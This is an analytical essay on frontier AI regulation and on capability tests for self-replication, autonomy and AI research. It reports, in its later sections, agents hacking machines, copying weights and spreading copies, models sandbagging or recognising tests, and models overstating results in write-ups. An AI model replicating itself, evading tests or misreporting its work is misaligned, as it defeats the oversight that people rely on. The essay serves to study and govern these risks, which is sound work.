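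On balance, threat models best explain why companies demoted replication, and cost best explains why Anthropic reduced the duties tied to AI research. Measurement influenced both decisions but does not explain the final definition. The evidence does not show how much each reason mattered in any one decision, because the same revision often improved the threat model and lowered the cost. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from its Level 3 security standard because it thought few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers lay elsewhere. This view of the threat was plausible, and the change also made the standard easier to meet.

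An appendix retains a conditional form of the pause. If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a model that meets the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot match their safety measures. Both conditions depend on what rival companies have built and how they protect it, which Anthropic has no power to inspect. GovAI concludes that a company that regards collective action as the central problem should press harder for regulation that binds all of its competitors.

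## Laws and international statements

Lawmakers worked from much the same list of capabilities as the companies, but in the European and American laws of 2023 to 2026, self-replication, self-improvement and autonomy hardly ever trigger a duty. Computing power or revenue usually determines which developers the law covers, and those developers must then assess the capabilities themselves.

### The European compute line

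The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because nobody can measure this directly, lawmakers added a threshold for training computation. Under *Article 51*, in the text the European Commission published after amendments in July 2026, regulators presume that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

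Recital 111, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law without creating duties, gives the reason for using training compute. Systemic risk comes from particularly high capabilities, but people may understand a model's full capabilities only after its release. Training compute was one of the relevant approximations available when the law took effect. The recital also calls for regulators to adjust the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and to supplement it with benchmarks.

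The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. *Annex XIII* (2024) lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- results on benchmarks and capability evaluations
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
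- the number of registered end-users

The annex mentions autonomy only under evaluations, alongside scalability and access to tools. Autonomy can contribute to a designation, but the annex sets no level at which it would be enough.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" or "training other models" among the risks that international approaches had identified. The EU's expert group had dropped self-improvement from its guidelines in 2019, and the recital partly restored it. But a developer whose model could copy itself would have no extra obligations unless the model also qualified as one with systemic risk.

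A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, because they have to reserve the computing power in advance anyway.

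A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of the developer's duties. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, including with fines, on 2 August 2026.

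### Working out a model's training compute

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The factor is six because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

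Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations, which is 3.6 times the EU threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would need 6.3 × 10^24 operations and fall below the threshold.

Developers can check the result against their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed used. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running for 105 days at 40 percent of that peak, also perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

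The Commission allows compute estimates to be off by 30 percent in either direction. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold without knowing it. This matters only for models near the threshold, and the error is small compared with the disagreements about whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

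The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers severe risks and was published in July 2025. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

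The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its possible sources include self-replication, self-improvement and autonomously creating or improving AI systems. The Code's longer list of capabilities to consider also includes automating AI research and operating autonomously. European policy therefore requires developers to examine as risks the abilities that the 2006 robo-rights paper treated as grounds for rights.

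For each of the four risks, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next tier and allow a safety margin for weak elicitation and other errors. They may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

On this point, the Code is stricter than Anthropic's 2026 policy, under which the company can report a high risk and still justify going ahead. But the Code lets each developer write its own criteria for acceptable risk. The main external check is the Commission's AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework and can question it.

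OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the European Code and California's law. The framework keeps the Code's definition of loss of control but shortens the Code's list of sources to misalignment, deception and self-improvement, which it names twice. It omits self-replication and power-seeking, although an example for the highest of its three tiers, a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", is close to self-replication.

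OpenAI's middle tier describes a model that broadly matches the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Evasion is hard to test for, because a model capable of it might hide that ability. OpenAI has partly addressed this by sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. It also calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement. That label accurately reflects the state of the science, but it fits poorly with the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable.

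### American compute and revenue conditions

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher general compute threshold than the EU later did. Companies had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. These thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined technical conditions. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example would have reached 36 percent of the general threshold.

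The order used compute to decide who had to report. The reports had to cover training plans, the protection of model weights and the results of safety tests, including any tests of self-replication. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had replaced the placeholder compute thresholds with a lasting rule.

California used the same compute threshold in SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

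METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the provision that connects these proxies to capabilities. A large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". California leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer but defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The ways this could happen include expert help with weapons, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's or user's control.

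These figures are far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. State law may therefore require a developer to consider accidents that its own policy leaves out.

| Measure | Compute condition | Other condition | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | Above 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Report training, security and test results to the government |
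| EU AI Act (2024) | Above 10^25, as a rebuttable presumption | The Commission can also designate models | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act (effective 2027) | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours |

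New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that applied to developers based on their spending on computing power. The governor's office negotiated a change to a revenue test, which brought the law closer to California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, also targets large frontier developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of them, beginning in 2028. Auditors may still have to judge a company against thresholds it wrote itself, but an outsider will check whether the company followed them.

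### Federal restrictions without a published threshold

According to Morrison Foerster (2025), President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws and seek a lighter national framework. Six months later, federal officials were intervening in the release of individual models.

The change followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its new Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June the president signed an order that called for a voluntary framework for frontier models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its publicly available counterpart, Fable, which removed both from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a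 De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that a framework is voluntary "in name only" when companies have seen what may happen if they refuse.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the government was deciding which companies could use new models. According to the same report, a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

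Critics of different political leanings agree with the Center for American Progress on the main point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto preapproval regime. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, describing it as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covered among the unanswered questions. A developer therefore could not test a model against the condition in advance, and a rival or a court could not check whether officials had applied it evenly. By contrast, under the EU presumption a developer knows the figure, can submit evidence against it and must receive reasons for a refusal.

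The federal approach had one advantage over a compute threshold, which was that officials could react to a specific ability soon after it appeared. Mythos drew attention for what it could do to computer networks, which a count of training operations would not have revealed. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This would still let officials act quickly, and would add a condition that people outside the administration could examine.

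### Red lines and international promises

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This red line covered both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Others concerned power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

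Unlike Asilomar Principle 22, the Beijing red line prohibits the ability to self-replicate instead of regulating it, and applies whether or not the system was designed to have it. The red line is also difficult to apply literally, because an agent with ordinary access to its own weights might already cross it, even if the agent could not keep a copy running. The scientists offered no test to separate that case from a dangerous one. They proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, which would have made the red line depend partly on a proxy such as compute.

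At a summit in Seoul two months later, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. Companies could base the thresholds on estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model, as well as, or instead of, capabilities, as long as someone could assess whether a model had breached them.

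By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, but METR counted only twelve that had published a policy. Nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, while those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. These three companies may still have kept the commitment, which permitted other kinds of threshold. Companies could therefore sign the same commitment and produce documents that outsiders would struggle to compare.

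In a separate statement in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability to evade human oversight, including through autonomous replication and adaptation without human permission. The statement committed governments to further work on thresholds but created no legal duty for developers.

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a national standards committee in September 2024, warned that AI might acquire outside resources and replicate itself. Version 2.0, issued a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It also proposed grading risks by an AI system's level of intelligence and the setting and scale of its use. The framework is non-binding guidance, and officials would need a way to measure "level of intelligence" before they could apply it consistently.

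### Why lawmakers use proxies

Legal duties need a condition that a developer can recognise before it breaks the law. A developer knows how much compute it plans to use before training starts, but it can't test the model until the model exists. According to the Commission's guidelines, training compute also combines model size and data in one number that is reasonably easy to estimate. Regulators can calculate that number the same way even if they disagree about the dangers of AI.

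Training compute is also harder to dispute in court than a claim about dangerous ability, because a count of training operations does not depend on how the model is tested. If a statute used a phrase such as "able to replicate autonomously", a company could argue about the choice of tasks, the number of attempts and whether the test conditions were realistic.

The European presumption relies on a proxy but allows exceptions. The developer, who knows most about the model, has the burden of showing that an exception is justified. This seems better than a fixed limit, as long as the Commission has enough technical staff to assess the developer's evidence.

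A revenue condition spares small firms the cost of preparing frameworks and audits, and companies already record revenue in their accounts. But revenue is weak evidence of a model's capability, because a well-funded company could train a very capable model before selling anything. California reduces this problem by applying some duties to frontier developers below the revenue limit. The state's legislators also acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies or models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

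### Where compute stops tracking ability

A fixed compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. It becomes too broad as computing gets cheaper and many developers pass a level that only a few leaders once reached. The chairs who drafted the European Code assumed that the heaviest duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

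Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The legislature amended other parts of the Act that July but left the threshold unchanged.

The threshold becomes too narrow as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a capability that took 10^25 operations when the Act came into force would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, roughly a ninth of the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models, but it would also exempt more of these efficient ones.

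The EU's underlying definition does not solve this problem, because it compares models with the most advanced ones at the time. A model that could help an amateur build a weapon might fall outside the definition once rivals released stronger models, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. The Commission could still designate it if officials noticed the danger.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, creates another gap because the Commission does not require developers to count the compute that trained the stronger model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates a trillion tokens of training text. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 operations. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The total of 2 ×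 10^24 is a fifth of the EU threshold, although the smaller model may have acquired some of the larger model's skills.

Computing power used after training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model can reason for longer or attempt the same problem many times without any change in its training compute. If it solves a task 10 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Repeated attempts help most where a computer can check for success, such as whether code has broken into a test system.

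The Code of Practice partly addresses this weakness. Signatories must consider the computing power available when people use a model, and they can treat growth in that power as a reason for further tests. These duties apply only to models that the Act already covers, so a small model that becomes dangerous when run with a lot of computing power could fall outside them unless the Commission designated it.

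## Controlled tests of replication, autonomy and AI research ability

The European and Californian rules, like the company policies, depend on tests that work. Since 2023, researchers have built many tests, which usually show whether a model completed particular tasks. It is much harder to determine whether a model that completed them has the capability named in a trigger, or whether one that failed lacks it.

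### Anthropic's five tasks

Anthropic's 2023 replication test had five sample tasks, including the worm and the Flask administration page. In the other three, a model had to set up a convincing imitation of a web service, retrain a small open model to add a hidden behaviour, and break into a deliberately insecure server. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing for each try, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. With ten tries at each task, the test could cost up to $50,000.

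Anthropic also set rules for elicitation. Staff would train the model in general computer use and on tasks similar to those in the tests, in a way that made refusals unlikely. Someone would then read the records of failed attempts, because a model that got stuck in a loop might succeed after a small change to the software around it.

A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. If the chance of success on each try is *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. If *p* is 10 percent, the model has about a 65 percent chance of passing.

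To meet the threshold, the model had to pass at least half of the five tasks, which means three or more. A model with a 65 percent chance of passing each task would meet the threshold about 76 percent of the time.

| Success rate per try | Chance of passing one task | Chance of meeting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

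A model that failed nine tries in ten would therefore usually have triggered Level 3 safeguards. This was partly deliberate, because Anthropic expected that a developer could easily raise a 10 percent success rate much higher. But luck strongly affects the result. If two teams tested the same model with a true success rate of 10 percent, they would reach opposite conclusions about 36 percent of the time. Using 25 tasks of the same difficulty would make the result more consistent, since the model would then meet the threshold about 94 percent of the time.

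The Flask task was ordinary web programming, so the test partly measured general skill. A model that always passed that task but succeeded in only 5 percent of tries at each of the other four would have a 53 percent chance of meeting the threshold, compared with 32 percent for a model that succeeded in 5 percent of tries at all five. A model could also meet the threshold without completing the worm task, the only one that required software to spread from one machine to another. Anthropic said it would refine the tasks, partly to avoid false positives.

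### Testing the parts of replication

Anthropic developed its test with advice from ARC Evals, which later became METR. ARC Evals had already run a similar study, reported in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers connected language models to software tools to make four simple agents, and gave them 12 tasks related to autonomous replication and adaptation. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

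The researchers still warned that the next generation of models, with perhaps 100 times as much effective compute, might be capable of ARA. They said their tests gave little assurance about that generation unless developers also tested models during training. Anthropic's plan to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute fits this advice, since a hundredfold increase would include three rounds of tests.

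In 2025 Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a larger set of tests. It covers the four steps an escaping system would have to complete, from obtaining resources to persisting on other machines. Air, Volkov and colleagues report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 families of tasks.

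That score counts a success in any of ten tries, so an agent that succeeded in only 7 percent of independent tries would reach it. RepliBench also scores each skill separately, so an agent can do well without ever producing a working copy of itself. Still, AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, although AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

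### The Fudan claims

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole replication process. They told two agents, running on openly available models from Meta and Alibaba, to replicate themselves on the local device, and did not intervene further. A trial succeeded if the agent produced a separate, running copy with the same functions. The agent based on Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials, and the one based on Alibaba's model succeeded in nine of ten.

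The result was genuine, but the task was fairly easy. Each agent started in the folder that held its own code and weights, on a machine with enough processors to run two copies. It had to work out how the installation fitted together, copy it and start the copy, which took about 30 steps in one recorded trial. It did not have to steal protected weights, pay for computing or avoid detection. In one scenario, which the researchers called shutdown avoidance, the agent copied itself because someone had added code telling it to do so when it received a shutdown signal.

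In a second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems on a somewhat harder version in which the agent now had to log in to a target device, find out what software was missing and install it. Eleven systems succeeded in at least one of ten trials. One of these systems had 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

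Ten trials give a very rough estimate of a success rate. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 40 percent. But one well-documented success is enough to show that something is possible, and the Fudan group had many.

The group also used its results to question OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's reports that their models had little ability to replicate. It suggested that models that failed the companies' tests might succeed with different agent software. The Fudan software required a model to plan three steps ahead and write down what it had learned and what it still lacked. The group complained that the companies had published too little detail for others to repeat their tests.

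Weak elicitation may well have lowered the companies' scores, but the Fudan studies cannot show that it did. Outsiders cannot copy the weights of OpenAI's and Google's best models, so the researchers tested different models on a different task. The higher success rates could have come from better software, an easier task or both.

Much of the disagreement was about how to interpret the Beijing red line, which did not specify a test. Read literally, it prohibited an ability that the Fudan agents had. But if the line was meant to mark AI that people would struggle to shut down, the experiments did not show that anyone had crossed it.

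Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence on replication as "speculative", the lowest grade on their scale. They compared two studies, one from Fudan and AISI's RepliBench, and judged that the results pointed in opposite directions. The results could both be correct, because the Fudan group tested an easy version of the whole replication task, while AISI tested harder versions of its parts.

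### A full test across several machines

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research went further by requiring agents to break into another machine, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

The table follows three generations of Claude models through the process. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

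| Runs reaching each stage | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the copied model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| The copy answered requests | 2 (6%) | 6 (16%) | 29 (81%) |

All three models took control of the target almost every time, so a test of hacking alone would have shown no difference between them. Opus 4 mostly failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 usually copied them but rarely got the copy to work, and Opus 4.6 overcame both problems. One weak skill can make a model fail the whole task, and a small improvement in that skill can raise the overall success rate very quickly. Testers who measure skills separately may therefore get a false alarm while a model lacks one essential skill, and very little warning when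 it acquires that skill.

OpenAI's models showed a similar jump in success rate, from 0 percent with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. The 33 percent excludes the 46 of 82 runs in which GPT-5.4 refused. Counting those runs as failures would reduce it to 15 percent. The lower figure may be better for a user who cannot get around the refusals, but the higher one is more relevant to someone who stole the model and could retrain it to comply.

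The highest scores in the study came from Claude and GPT agents that installed a copy of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. They used Qwen because outsiders cannot obtain the weights of Claude or GPT models. This is not strictly self-replication under the Fudan group's definition, which requires a copy to have the same functions as the original. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33 percent of runs. In a separate demonstration, that model spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single initial instruction.

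Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. Each had one simple weakness and no security software, and stored login details where real applications rarely do. The researchers also gave the agent its target, whereas an escaped model would need to find vulnerable machines with enough graphics processors to run it. A critic quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about models escaping on their own.

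These are good reasons not to treat 81 percent as the chance of a successful escape, but they do not show that a stronger model would fail against a defended target. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which would give a population of copies a high potential growth rate. But nobody was trying to stop the replication, so the experiment could not test whether copies would multiply faster than people removed them.

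The researchers told the agents to replicate, so the experiment also measured ability rather than inclination. Ability is enough to meet a capability trigger, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already demoted replication as a trigger by the time of these results. A model's success in such a test therefore no longer required new safeguards by itself.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to attempt most of them. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results.

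A simple version of the curve is *P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*). Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has a 50 percent chance on a 12-hour task. Its chance is 80 percent on a three-hour task and 20 percent on a 48-hour one.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It is therefore an indirect measure of autonomy.

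METR's time-horizon estimates rose quickly in 2026. In January, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

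She also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had completed most of the available tasks and few long ones remained. At a doubling every four months, that range spans more than 14 months of progress. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

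In November METR extended the test with much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models continued to improve rapidly on tasks that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

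A trigger worded in expert hours is also somewhat imprecise, because the time a task takes depends on how well the expert knows the work. METR's human testers are skilled but new to each task, like a recently hired contractor. Someone who already knew the software might finish far sooner, so the same task could count as eight hours or as two. Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 policies both relied on tasks of two to eight expert hours, but neither specified how familiar the expert should be with the work.

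METR's results also suggest that repeated tries at a task are not independent. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with an independent 50 percent chance on each try would pass nearly all such tasks within ten tries, but GPT-5 would probably pass only about two-thirds. A rule that counts one success in ten tries as a pass is therefore less lenient than it would be if tries were independent, at least for a model whose failures come from a consistent gap in ability.

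### Tests of AI research

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts, working under conditions equivalent to those of the agents. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. But the experts made better use of extra time, and scored about twice as high as the best agents when each had 32 hours in total.

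RE-Bench rested on the sensible argument that if agents do much worse than experts with the same resources, they probably cannot automate the experts' work. Matching the experts would not show that agents can automate it, because an agent could do as well on seven well-defined tasks and still be unable to choose a promising question or recognise a misleading result. The test was therefore most useful while models were failing it. METR later included its tasks in the collection it uses to measure time horizons, a collection that leading models have nearly exhausted.

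Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models a task closer to invention. Its InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tests whether a model can discover a training method as good as one in a recent human paper it has never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

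This is good evidence that neither model could reliably replace a successful AI researcher in October 2026. But Epoch chose a human method already known to work. Most researchers who try to invent a training method do not produce one as good, and the paper's success does not show how many ideas its authors or their colleagues had tried before. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same starting point and budget and measure how often they reached the same gain. The test also covers only one discovery, and a model might do much better on another.

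InnovationEval also goes out of date quickly. Two newer models already knew about the human method, so Epoch could no longer test whether they would discover it. They did better than the other models but still did not fully solve the task. To keep using the test, researchers will need a steady supply of discoveries made after each model's training data ends.

In a test published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two open-ended research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the test, reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to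 explore and the length of the paper.

Short tasks with automatic scores are unlikely to expose these weaknesses, because someone else has already chosen the goal and decided what counts as success. Epoch AI found a similar gap in ordinary office work when it tried six models on tasks its own staff do. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

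These results are evidence against the models tested having reached a trigger based on replacing a company's research staff, such as the one in Anthropic's current policy. They are less informative about whether the models could accelerate research, because an agent that cannot choose a research direction could still speed up the work of a researcher who chooses it.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, which is closer to what many triggers describe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

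The trial resembles the experiment that Karnofsky described as ideal but impossible, with safe work in place of an actual weapon. It also tests whether beginners can carry out a procedure, which written questions leave out. A model may explain a procedure correctly, but a beginner can still contaminate a sample, misread an instruction or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. A high score on biology questions could therefore activate a trigger about helping novices even if the model gives them little practical help.

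A null result in a trial of this size does not rule out meaningful uplift. Suppose the researchers had divided the participants evenly and 20 percent of those without AI had succeeded. The success rate with AI would have to be about 41 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference. A rise from 20 to 30 percent would matter a great deal for a dangerous task, but the trial would probably miss it.

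Another limitation is that the results, published in February 2026, concerned models from the middle of 2025. METR's estimated time horizons had grown several-fold between those dates, so the trial could support a conclusion about models that were then widely available but not about the newest ones. Repeating it for every new model would be slow and expensive.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of a quicker way to test how much models help with AI research. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

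The pilot compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people worked than they would have without AI. It also covered one task with a clear numerical goal, so the figure does not apply to a whole laboratory's research. Still, the design does not require researchers who work without AI, who are becoming hard to find. If METR repeats it with each new model, it can estimate how quickly uplift is growing.

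### Saturation, elicitation and test recognition

A test is saturated when models complete so much of it that their scores no longer show which is more capable. A test meant to rule out a dangerous ability stops being useful earlier, once models begin to pass it, as happened with RE-Bench.

Longer tasks postpone the problem but cost more to build. METR would have to pay someone for a month to time a month-long project, and pay several people to get a reliable average. Cotra notes that the completion times for METR's longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Long tasks are also harder to score automatically, because they may have many acceptable results.

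Weak elicitation causes the opposite problem, a score that is too low. Software that manages a long task badly can hide a model's ability. In the Palisade study, when the Qwen models agreed to the task and broke in but then failed, it was usually because they ran out of working memory or the file transfer took too long. Palisade had not optimised the software for these models and thought that doing so might raise the success rates. Developers can reduce this problem by putting more effort into elicitation, but they cannot prove that no better method exists, and someone who steals the model or a clever user may find one after the tests are over.

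A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In 2023, Anthropic warned that a misaligned Level 4 model might be able to hide its abilities under some testing methods. A tester who saw only the low score would then wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability being tested.

Uuk and colleagues found mixed evidence that models had this kind of awareness. They judged situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to understand and use facts about its own circumstances, "weakly implausible" for models released up to mid-2025. Some apparent self-knowledge could have been memorised text. Their judgment covers older models and depended heavily on how strictly they scored the studies, so it gives little assurance about current ones. Testers can partly guard against a model hiding an ability by training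 a copy of it on similar tasks before the test, as Anthropic planned to do in 2023. A model that has learned to do such tasks well may be less able to hide the ability, although a sufficiently capable one might still do so.

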